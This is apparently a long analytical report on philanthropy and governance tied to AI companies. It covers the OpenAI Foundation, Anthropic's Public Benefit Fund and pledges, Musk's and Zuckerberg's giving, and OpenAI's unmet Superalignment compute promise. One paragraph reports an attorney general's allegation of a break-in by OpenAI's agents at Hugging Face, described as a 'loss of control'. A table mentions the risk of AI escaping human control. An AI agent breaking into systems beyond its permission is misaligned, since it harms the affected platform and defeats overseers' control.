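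Almost all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a fall in their price would reduce what it can give. If the shares lost half their value, the $25 billion it has promised would be 30% of its assets instead of 15%. The Foundation could sell shares and spread its investments, as Norway's oil fund does, without losing control of OpenAI, because its control rests on its right to appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. But it would miss part of the gain if OpenAI kept growing.

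The concentration also affects decisions about safety, because caution can lower the value of the Foundation's stake. Taylor presents the concentration as an advantage, since commercial success raises that value and so pays for more charity. But if delaying a model for safety reasons lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion on paper, over eight times what it approved in grants between April and December 2026. The loss would matter less to the Foundation, which spends 0.6% of its assets, than to a charity that needed the money soon, but the directors would still see it in the accounts.

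### Overlapping boards

The Foundation oversees the company through a board with mostly the same members as the company's own, and Taylor chairs both. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors sat on both boards, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. As charity trustees, they would have to decide whether to replace themselves as company directors. The public has no vote on either board, though Altman has separately proposed giving people a direct stake in AI. Several of the Foundation's managers also come from OpenAI, including three of the five whose appointments Taylor announced in March.

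In reply, the Foundation points to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI and can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not a director of the company. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He attends meetings of the company's board without a vote. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and argued that such people strengthen its governance. It also credits the two attorneys general with improving the structure.

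Christiano knows enough to question the company's safety claims, and he does not share the other directors' duties to the company. However, his appointment does not give independent directors a majority. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he must stay out of all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

One of those attorneys general, California's Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He described a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, but they concern practices that the Foundation's own committee is responsible for overseeing.

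## Anthropic's share fund and donation pledges

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the source of its wealth, but no charity controls Anthropic. Instead, the company, its employees and its seven co-founders have each promised to give away shares. Anthropic announced the largest new commitment, its Public Benefit Fund, on 18 October 2026, a month before its listing. According to Sultan and Shah, the company said at the time that roughly 20% of its shares would go to public purposes.

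That total combines the Fund's shares, employees' donations with the company's matching gifts, and the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their wealth, though the three have very different terms.

| Commitment | Who controls the shares | How firm it is | When money can flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board, through a company-owned LLC | Anthropic has issued the shares but still owns the Fund | No timetable |
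| Employees' donations | Each employee, until the gift | Depends on employees keeping their pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match | Anthropic, until the employee gives | Anthropic has reserved shares to meet its obligations | When the employee gives |
| Founders' pledges | Each founder | Not binding | Mostly within a year of the listing, if the founder chooses |

### A fund that the company owns

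Anthropic issued 846,840,960 shares to a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The shares amount to a little under 5% of the company, counting stock options and similar claims, and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. The subsidiary is an LLC, like the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, though it belongs to a company rather than a couple.

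The shares therefore remain under Anthropic's control. Accounting rules treat shares held by a company's own subsidiary much like shares the company never issued. Other shareholders give up value only when the subsidiary gives the shares away, or sells them and spends the proceeds outside the company. Anthropic can't claim a charitable tax deduction until then, because it hasn't yet given anything to anyone else.

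Anthropic owns the Fund, so it decides what the Fund does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has some indirect influence through the directors it elects, but it does not approve grants. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The Fund holds Class N shares, which carry no vote on ordinary matters, according to thezvi's account of the filing. They generally become ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated owner receives them, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic's managers therefore can't use the Fund's shares to outvote other shareholders, but an independent charity that received them would gain votes.

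Anthropic has ruled out using the Fund's equity for lobbying or political contributions in any country. In October, the company had not yet said who would choose the recipients, who would be eligible or when payments would begin, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. A later board could change the Fund's purposes or move the shares back to the parent company unless the governing documents prevent it.

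Anthropic has linked only one sum to the Fund, $200 million for studying and addressing the effects of AI on workers. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes it as the Fund's first commitment, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes it as a promise the company made before it announced the Fund. The sum is about 0.3% of what the Fund's shares were worth at the offer price. A private foundation with the same assets would have to distribute about $3.5 billion a year.

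### How the Fund could grow

Anthropic's board can add up to 2% of the company's shares to the Fund each time the share price rises by 50%. The first threshold is $124.50, one and a half times the offer price. Anthropic can't reach the threshold just by selling new shares, because that raises the value of the whole company but not of each share.

Suppose Anthropic's value rises from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion, with no change in the number of shares, and the board adds the full 2%. The original 5% stake grows from $75 billion to $112.5 billion, and the new shares add $45 billion. The Fund then has 7% of the company, worth $157.5 billion. It has gained $82.5 billion, or 11% of the $750 billion increase. Without the extra shares, it would have gained 5% of the increase.

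Later thresholds depend on whether the rises compound. Mint refers to each "successive" rise of 50%, which suggests that each threshold is 50% above the last. The second would then be $186.75. UA.News instead compares each rise with the offer price, which could mean equal steps of $41.50 and a second threshold of $166. The table shows the Fund's stake under both readings if the board always adds the full 2%.

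| Value of Anthropic, $ trillion | Stake if the thresholds compound | Stake if the steps are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 2.25 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% |
| 6 | 11% | 17% |
| 15 | 15% | 41% |

The difference is small at first, but after a tenfold rise it would be almost $4 trillion. Compounding is the more plausible reading, because few boards would agree to a rule that could put 41% of the company into a fund to be given away.

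The board's discretion matters more than the arithmetic, because the board can add the full 2%, a smaller amount or nothing. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant is much harder to trigger, but it gives the Foundation a right to the shares. Anthropic's Fund has no such right. Only the shareholders could sue the directors, and they would gain financially if the board refused to add shares.

### Employees' donations and the company match

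Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for every one pledged by newer staff. If an early employee gives $1 million, charities therefore receive $4 million in total. About half of the employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

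Anthropic's promise to match employees' donations is firmer than the Fund's growth rule. The company reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges employees made before 30 September, and it has already recorded some of the cost, including the $2 billion charge in the third quarter. But it hands over the shares only if employees make their own gifts, and the value of the match depends on the share price at that time.

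TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic might add about $53 billion, an average of $2.30 for each dollar pledged. If Anthropic matches every pledge in full, about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from employees with the 3-to-1 rate. Longer-serving employees therefore have most of the influence over where this money goes.

Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. The general waiting period ends on 18 May. Even then, gifts may stay for some time in donor-advised funds. Anthropic has partnered with Daffy and other providers of these funds. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects these younger donors to give quickly, but his company benefits when they open accounts.

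Employees who pledge shares to charity can also gain votes. Anthropic has created Class E shares for non-founder employees that carry votes on certain special matters but no claim on profits. thezvi reports that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged. Since the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the donation programme also affects who controls Anthropic. Employees therefore have a reason to pledge even if they care more about the company's direction than about charity.

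### The founders' 80%

Each of the seven founders held between 241 million and 246 million shares on 30 September 2026, including some stock options, according to Financial Express's report on the amended prospectus. At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and the seven together were worth $141 billion. If they gave away 80 per cent, they would donate about $113 billion, close to KSL's figure of $112 billion, and each would keep about $4 billion.

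The Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in Dagens PS, points out that the pledges are not binding and that the founders can withdraw them. Mint describes the founders as having promised to give the shares away "eventually", so a founder who had given nothing after ten years would not have broken the pledge.

The seven founders planned to sell some of their shares in the offering itself. Each intended to sell 3,378,378 shares, which would have raised $250 million at the prospectus's assumed price of $74. At the final price of $83, those shares would raise about $280 million per founder, or almost $2 billion in total. The founders' combined 23.6 million shares match the roughly 24 million existing shares in the offering, so they probably had cash to give well before their one-year waiting period ended.

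US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that at least one co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. He said the gift would come within weeks, soon after the listing.

The founders can keep their promise without losing control of Anthropic. Each can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they owned at the listing and still have a say over the single share that gives the group its majority of votes. This removes a common reason for founders to postpone large gifts. It also means a founder with about $400 million of stock could still share control of a company worth more than $1 trillion.

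### What the $156 billion counts

TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic's listing could send up to about $156 billion to charity, according to UA.News. The prospectus gives most of the share counts needed to check this figure, but not the number of shares covered by employees' own pledges. In the table, that number is TechCrunch's $23 billion figure for these pledges divided by about $95, the share price TechCrunch appears to have used.

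| Commitment | Shares, million | Value at $83, $ billion | Value at $95, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 80 |
| Company match | More than 550 | 46 | 52 |
| Employees' own pledges | About 240 | 20 | 23 |
| Total without the founders | About 1,640 | 136 | 156 |
| Founders' 80% | About 1,360 | 113 | 129 |
| Total with the founders | About 3,000 | 249 | 285 |

The estimate is consistent with the share counts, but it leaves out the founders' pledges, which are larger than any other commitment. It also depends heavily on the share price. At the first trade, $111.50, the same shares were worth about $183 billion. Dagens PS reported that the price fell below $83 on 24 November, five days after the listing. At that price, the shares were worth less than $136 billion.

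Just over half of the $156 billion is the Fund's stake, which still belongs to a subsidiary of Anthropic. Another third is shares the company has reserved for the match. The rest is stock employees have pledged. The figure is therefore an estimate of what charities and other recipients might eventually get, and the Fund could spend part of its stake on direct payments to people instead of gifts to charity.

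Anthropic's figure of roughly 20% includes the founders' commitments. Together, all the commitments come to about 3 billion shares, which is about 17% of the company if options and similar claims count, and about 23% of the shares implied by its narrower value of $1.1 trillion. So 20% is a reasonable round figure, but more than a third of it consists of pledges that seven people can withdraw.

### Where the money is likely to go

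The Fund's most likely first use is work on jobs. When Anthropic announced the Fund, it wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" than its existing $200 million commitment on the labour market. Its examples were large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic had not announced a budget or chosen recipients for either.

Direct payments would make little difference to recipients unless they were limited to a small part of the population. If the Fund sold all its shares at the offer price and divided the proceeds, about $70 billion, among about 340 million US residents, each would receive a single payment of about $207. Alaska paid its residents $1,200 each in 2026 alone. The same $70 billion could give $10,000 to each of 7 million people who had lost their jobs.

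Employees choose their own causes, so their donations are harder to predict. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good. Its supporters often favour global health, animal welfare and reducing risks from AI. Anthropic's early history makes the prediction plausible. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, shared a car as doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good.

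The numbers are less clear, but the Financial Times, as cited by Dagens PS, reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages such pledges. That is equal to only about 1% of the current workforce. But early employees have larger stakes and a better donation match, so a small group of them could still direct a large part of the money.

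Charities have begun to prepare for more donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones, so it has raised investment to increase the supply of phones that cost about $15 each. In July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work later. Coefficient's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, a gift separate from the company's 20%.

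Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. He expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He has spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving may matter more. For safety groups, the larger problem may be how quickly they can use new money.

Few of these charities are spending the money in advance. Effective altruists have lost one large donor before: Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic who promised to give away much of his fortune and is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Shorb told the Associated Press that the movement has learned not to depend too much on any one funder. Although Anthropic's employees are separate donors, almost all their pledged wealth is in the company's shares,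 so a fall in the share price would reduce all their gifts at once.

Forecasts for the wider AI industry are also uncertain. In a blog post in May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, about four times what the Gates Foundation planned to spend in 2026. But intended giving may not all become grants, and Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned that distributing so much money well is hard.

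### Anthropic's reasons and the criticisms

Anthropic's main argument for an LLC is flexibility. A US charity can help individuals, but it must show that each payment serves a charitable purpose, which an LLC does not have to do. The company also argues that its safety research, biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits belong in the business because they have commercial value as well as public benefits. The Fund is meant for work that the business would not pay for on its own.

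The flexibility is useful if nobody yet knows what harm AI will do to workers, because a charity's fixed purpose might be the wrong one in ten years. But Anthropic could have kept much of this freedom while giving up some control, for example by letting independent trustees choose the recipients or by setting a minimum yearly payout. In October it promised to publish more about the Fund's governance in the following months, and those details will show how much discretion it wants to keep.

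Anthropic defends the founders' control on similar grounds. In its filing, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of their shares. A large grant to the Fund could be one such decision, so the warning may make it easier for the board to add shares, though it doesn't pressure the board to do so.

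Dagens PS raises the same objection that critics made to Rockefeller's foundation, that donations on this scale give a few rich people too much influence over society. The problem is more serious for Anthropic because it sells the technology whose effects it wants to study and relieve. If the Fund paid for research on job losses, economists who depended on its grants might hesitate to publish results that would hurt the company.

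The timing also gives critics a reason to suspect the company's motives. Anthropic announced the Fund eight days before the date of its prospectus, when it needed goodwill from investors, regulators and the public. But a wish for good publicity doesn't explain the whole arrangement, because the founders made their pledges before the company announced the Fund, and the match costs shareholders far more than most publicity campaigns. Publicity better explains the parts that cost least, such as announcing a large stake without saying when any of it will be spent.

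The growth rule also creates a conflict of interest. The Fund receives more shares if AI progress goes well for Anthropic, but may receive none if the company slows down for safety reasons. A director who wants more money for charity therefore has a reason to favour faster growth. The OpenAI Foundation faces a similar conflict, but Anthropic's rule makes it stronger because the Fund's stake grows along with the share price.

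Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" instead. If the Fund's shares were split equally among US residents, each person would get about two and a half. People could sell their shares or vote with them, and Anthropic would immediately lose control of the money. But someone who had lost a job to AI would get no more than anyone else, and people in other countries would get nothing.

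## Founders' own projects: Musk and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each founded a company that now spends heavily on AI, and each still holds most of the shareholder votes (about 82% at SpaceX for Musk and about 61% at Meta for Zuckerberg). Musk keeps nearly all his wealth in his companies. He has promised some SpaceX shares to American children, and his foundation mainly funds a school project of his own. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, have promised almost all their Meta shares to an organisation they own, which now works mostly on biology.

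### SpaceX's listing and Musk's pay

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and raised about $85.7 billion, the largest initial public offering ever, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026). Because of the merger, investors who wanted a share of the rockets and satellites also had to finance AI data centres. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and SpaceX is an ordinary corporation.

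The prospectus makes Musk's pay package depend on both SpaceX's share price and the establishment of a Mars colony of at least one million people (Fortune, 2026). The Mars condition probably has little effect on his decisions. In 2016 Musk estimated that a self-sustaining settlement would take 40 to 100 years from the first crewed flight. He is 55, so he would be over 95 even on the shortest schedule. He also owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, a stake worth about $780 billion in late November 2026, so he gains far more from a rise in the share price than he could from most pay packages.

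### Is Mars insurance or prestige?

Musk argues that humanity will eventually die out if it stays on one planet. A large asteroid, a nuclear war or an engineered virus could kill everyone on Earth, but a city on Mars would carry on if it could survive without supplies from Earth. It would also offer some protection against dangers nobody has thought of yet. Some philosophers think avoiding extinction matters enormously, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk could justify a very large cost.

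The cost of a city on Mars depends mainly on transport. Musk has estimated that a self-sufficient city would need about a million tonnes of cargo. In 2024 he put the cost of landing a tonne on Mars at about $1 billion, and wrote that it had to fall to $100,000. Excluding the cost of the city itself, transport would cost $100 billion at his target price, $1 trillion at $1 million a tonne, and $1,000 trillion at the 2024 price, which is many times the output of the world economy.

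The timescale is just as uncertain. Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only once every 26 months, so there are about 18 opportunities in 40 years. Moving a million people in that time would mean sending around 55,000 at each opportunity, on 550 ships with 100 passengers each. Starship, the rocket SpaceX is developing for these flights, first reached orbit in September 2026. In February of that year, Musk wrote that SpaceX would focus first on a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas Mars would take more than twenty.

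Until a Mars settlement can make its own medicines, computer chips and spare parts, it provides no insurance, because it would die soon after Earth did. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. How much a finished city would help depends on the danger. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects within a hundred years.

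| Danger | Ord's estimate | Would a self-sufficient Mars city help? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, unless the war reached Mars |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, if quarantine held |
| AI that escapes human control | 1 in 10 | Probably not, since it could reach Mars too |

Asteroids are the weakest argument for settling Mars on these estimates, though the most familiar. They are also cheap to guard against. Astronomers have already found most of the asteroids wide enough to threaten civilisation, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one with a mission that cost about $325 million. A pandemic is a better argument, but preparing for one would also cost less than settling Mars. In 2021 the White House proposed a programme of vaccines, protective equipment and early warning that would cost $65 billion over seven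 to ten years, less than SpaceX raised at its listing.

If a Mars city cost $1 trillion and reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which is a generous assumption, the $65 billion programme would have to reduce that chance by only 0.065 points to achieve as much per dollar. That is about 2% of Ord's estimate of the pandemic risk, and the protection would begin within years. Sealed shelters on Earth, where air and water are readily available, could also preserve a small population through a pandemic.

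For the coming decades, then, Mars is better described as a prestige project than as an insurance policy, because the protection it is meant to provide is available sooner and for less money by other means. The insurance argument is stronger over many centuries, when no shelter on Earth could replace a second planet. But on that timescale waiting would do little harm, since rockets will probably become cheaper in the meantime for commercial reasons.

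So far, SpaceX has spent more of its new wealth on AI than on Mars. About 84% of its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to AI. Capital spending excludes much of the research on Starship, but Starship is also meant to launch satellites, so only part of its cost counts as spending on Mars. Apollo had a deadline and a budget that Congress voted on each year, but SpaceX has given investors no comparable plan for Mars, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company is keeping to its stated purpose.

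### SpaceX shares for American children

On 19 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund, Musk promised to give every child in the United States one SpaceX share in 2027. The Los Angeles Times valued the promise at nearly $11 billion, based on 73 million children and that day's closing price of $147.96.

On 25 November, Musk increased the promise to two shares for every child, one from SpaceX in December and one from him in June 2027, when he is first allowed to sell or give away his stock. The shares will go into Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. SpaceX shares had fallen to $127.44 by the time Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, calculated that two shares for each of nearly 70 million accounts would be worth almost $18 billion, or about $255 per child.

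The company has committed to less than Musk's announcement suggests. SpaceX (2026) promised a share only to each "currently active" account and warned that the gift could depend on approvals from the government and others. The government had opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and parents must claim an account before they can manage it. SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts count as active. If only 10 million accounts qualified, the two shares per account would be worth about $2.5 billion in total.

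SpaceX will issue new shares for its half of the gift, so all its shareholders will pay through a slightly smaller stake in the company. The table breaks down the cost at the November price, assuming 70 million accounts qualify.

| Source of the shares | Cost to Musk, $ billion | Cost to other shareholders, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's new shares | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Musk's own shares | 8.9 | 0 |
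| Total | 12.9 | 4.9 |

Musk would therefore bear almost three-quarters of the cost, about 1.6% of his fortune, which Forbes put at $812 billion on 21 November. The gift hardly affects his control, because the new shares carry one vote each and his main class of stock carries ten per share. Lin found that issuing the new shares would reduce existing holders' voting power by only about 0.1%.

On 26 November, Musk added that he would donate another share to every child each year, but he did not explain how. Donating 70 million shares a year would use about 1.1% of his present stake annually. He could afford this, but he is not obliged to do it.

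Mother Jones called the October promises by Musk and Anthropic a misdirection, because giving people shares does nothing about weak regulation of AI or the jobs it may eliminate. The criticism is fair on safety, but the gift has real value for families, especially those with no other investments. Targeting the money would do more for poor children. Michael and Susan Dell limited their $6.25 billion gift to children aged 10 and under in areas below a certain income, and gave 25 million of them $250 each. If Musk and SpaceX divided their $18 billion among the same number of children, each would receive about $710.

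Families generally can't sell donated shares until five years have passed or the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. Until then, the value of each child's gift depends on a single company. Musk recommended holding the shares, and claimed that SpaceX could one day be worth "about a million times the current global economy" if it settled other planets and captured a millionth of the Sun's energy. He admitted that these goals were "absurdly difficult", and his claim can't be used to estimate what the shares will be worth when today's children can sell them.

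### The Musk Foundation

Musk's foundation predates his promises to children, and its money is much more firmly committed to charity because he can't take back what he has put in. It had about $16 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025* (Tronco, 2026). More than $310 million, over three-quarters of that year's grants, went to The Foundation, a separate nonprofit Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas, and perhaps later a university. These details come from the Indonesian article *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), which relays Fortune's reporting.

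| Year | Total grants, $ million | To The Foundation, $ million | To a donor-advised fund, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 474 | About 370 | 35 |
| 2025 | Almost 400 | More than 310 | 20 |

Most of the money has not yet gone to teaching. In its latest return, The Foundation reported less than $1 million in annual expenses and nearly $780 million in net assets, according to Observer's *Why Tech’s Richest Founders Keep Their Billion-Dollar Foundations Offline* (2026). A new university needs land, buildings and an endowment, so a large reserve could be justified. But Musk has published no budget or timetable that would let outsiders judge whether it is the right size.

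The Musk Foundation has also consistently been about a year behind on the grants that the payout rule requires. This is legal, because the rule allows a foundation an extra year to make up a shortfall. The Economist's *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving* found that the foundation had used this extra time in each of the four years before 2025 and still owed about $400 million at the end of 2024. Since payments normally go towards the oldest shortfall first, the 2025 grants would have done little more than clear that debt. The requirement for 2025 itself, roughly $750 million on assets of about $15 billion, would then fall due in 2026.

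Musk gave the foundation about $8 billion of Tesla stock in 2021 and 2022, when he faced very large tax bills. A founder who donates shares that have risen in value avoids tax on the gain and can deduct the full market value from taxable income, within limits. The public therefore loses tax revenue as soon as the founder makes the gift, but may wait many years for the charitable work.

Some smaller grants help places where Musk's companies operate. In 2025 the foundation gave $9.4 million for patient care in Memphis, where xAI built its Colossus data centre, and $5.9 million to a group there that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. It also gave to groups in southern Texas after a SpaceX rocket exploded and scattered debris there in 2021. Patients benefit whatever the motive, but the grants may also make local people less willing to object to the companies.

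The foundation lists safe AI as one of its five priorities, yet its largest grants have gone to the school project, and The Economist could find no clear strategy in the rest. It has little capacity to develop one. According to its *Return of Private Foundation*, it paid no salaries in 2024, and its three directors reported working a combined 2.1 hours a week. Such a small operation costs little to run, and one grantee praised its simple process. Musk has argued that it is easy to give money away for the appearance of goodness and hard to do real good with it. That difficulty is a reason to hire people who can find good projects, and with $16 billion he could afford to hire many.

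### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

In December 2015, Zuckerberg and Chan announced that they would give 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) during their lives. Facebook told investors that Zuckerberg would sell or give away no more than $1 billion of stock a year for the first three years, and that he intended to keep his majority of the votes.

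As an LLC, CZI can keep a large stake in one business indefinitely and pay for political campaigns, neither of which a private foundation may do. The couple gave up an immediate tax deduction in exchange. CZI makes some of its grants through a private foundation that must publish its tax returns, but the LLC does not have to publish its own.

CZI began with education, science and social policy. It funded software that lets pupils learn at their own pace, and gave money to campaigns on housing, immigration and criminal justice. In 2016 it set out to help cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century, and promised $3 billion for science over ten years. Part of that money paid for Biohub, a research institute that works with universities around San Francisco and has since expanded to other cities.

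CZI's focus gradually shifted to science. In 2025 it ended its funding for immigration campaigns, and a free school that Chan had founded for low-income families in East Palo Alto announced that it would close in 2026. That November, Zuckerberg and Chan made Biohub their main philanthropic project. They had spent about $4 billion on basic science in its first decade and planned to at least double that in the next, with an operating budget of around $1 billion a year.

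Chan and Zuckerberg said they had had the most impact in science. Their critics suspected a political motive, because CZI dropped its social causes while Meta was seeking better relations with the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, since Biohub began growing years earlier but the cuts to other programmes came quickly. The parents who lost the school had no way to challenge the decision.

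Biohub now focuses on combining AI with biology. Its scientists want to build computer models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic mutation, so that researchers can test ideas before trying them in the laboratory. The models need large amounts of data and compute. CZI has assembled a free database of gene activity in more than 100 million cells, and in 2023 it announced a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then among the largest for nonprofit life science research. It plans to have 10,000 chips by 2028.

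The 10,000-chip cluster would be very large for academic biology, with almost twice as many chips as Isambard-AI, but small for an AI company. Running continuously, it would provide about 88 million chip-hours a year, which would cost around $450 million at the price Anthropic pays SpaceX. Anthropic's lease provides the same number of hours in about eleven days.

CZI's data and published models are public goods, which even Meta's competitors can use. Nobody can yet show how many diseases the work will help to cure, but researchers can use the data even if those cures prove impossible. A half-finished Mars city, by contrast, would not protect anyone from extinction. CZI is a company and faces fewer legal restrictions than Musk's foundation, yet it has put more money into completed research than the foundation has put into any field.

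The sums are still small relative to the promise. Zuckerberg's fortune was about $220 billion at the end of 2025. Even if it stopped growing, giving away 99% of it over 40 years would take about $5.4 billion a year, more than five times Biohub's annual budget.

### Have signatories kept the Giving Pledge?

Zuckerberg signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 and Musk in 2012. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have joined. The pledge is a moral promise without legal force, and signatories don't have to report their progress.

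In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning US research group, tried to measure signatories' progress on the Giving Pledge by comparing their wealth with the gifts it could find in public records. Of the 57 US individuals and couples who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Among the living 2010 signatories, only John and Laura Arnold had given away at least half of their wealth. Of 22 US signatories who had died, eight had met the pledge.

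The organisation behind the pledge called the study misleading and its data incomplete. The study would miss anonymous gifts, and an estate can take years to distribute. Because the pledge allows people to give through their wills, a living billionaire who has given little has not broken it. The figure of eight out of 22 for signatories who have died is therefore a fairer test than the record of living signatories, though it covers few people and some of their gifts may still come to light.

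The count also favours the signatories by including gifts to private foundations, which can hold most of the money for decades. The institute estimated that the original group had given $206 billion, about 80% of it to such foundations. Musk has given at least $8 billion, about 1% of his present fortune, if gifts to his own foundation are included. The foundation's grants from 2021 to 2025 total about $1.4 billion, or 0.2% of his fortune, and more than half of that went to his school project.

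NDTV's *Elon Musk Donated $474 Million In 2024, Largely Towards Entities He Controls* reports roughly $1 billion in donations for 2021 to 2024, which is consistent with the $1.4 billion figure once the 2025 grants are added. *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* gives $1.4 billion for 2021 to 2024 alone, probably by mistake.

Donors can give away billions and still keep most of their money if their wealth grows quickly. For example, a founder might start with $10 billion, see the fortune grow by 10% a year before gifts, and give away 5% of it each year. After 20 years, the founder would have given $16.5 billion and still have $26.5 billion, so gifts would make up 38% of the two combined. At these rates, that share would approach half but never reach it. If the founder gave 10% a year instead, the fortune would stay at $10 billion and total gifts would match it after ten years.

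## Computing power for safety inside AI companies

An AI company can support safety research with chips as well as money. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline and committed a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, but the company disbanded the team ten months later.

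### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the promise to compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's compute was about to grow quickly. "Secured" could also include chips that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. These limits were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the safety work as using a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

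The team never received close to that amount, according to about six people familiar with its work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team's compute came from the normal budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute.

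One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise. But the company had presented the work as urgent, so few people would have expected it to hold back most of the compute until the final year.

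Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. But they agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, supported them publicly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman and then lost influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the team's budget depended heavily on one senior person who could argue for it.

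Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was merging the team into its broader research. By August, nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

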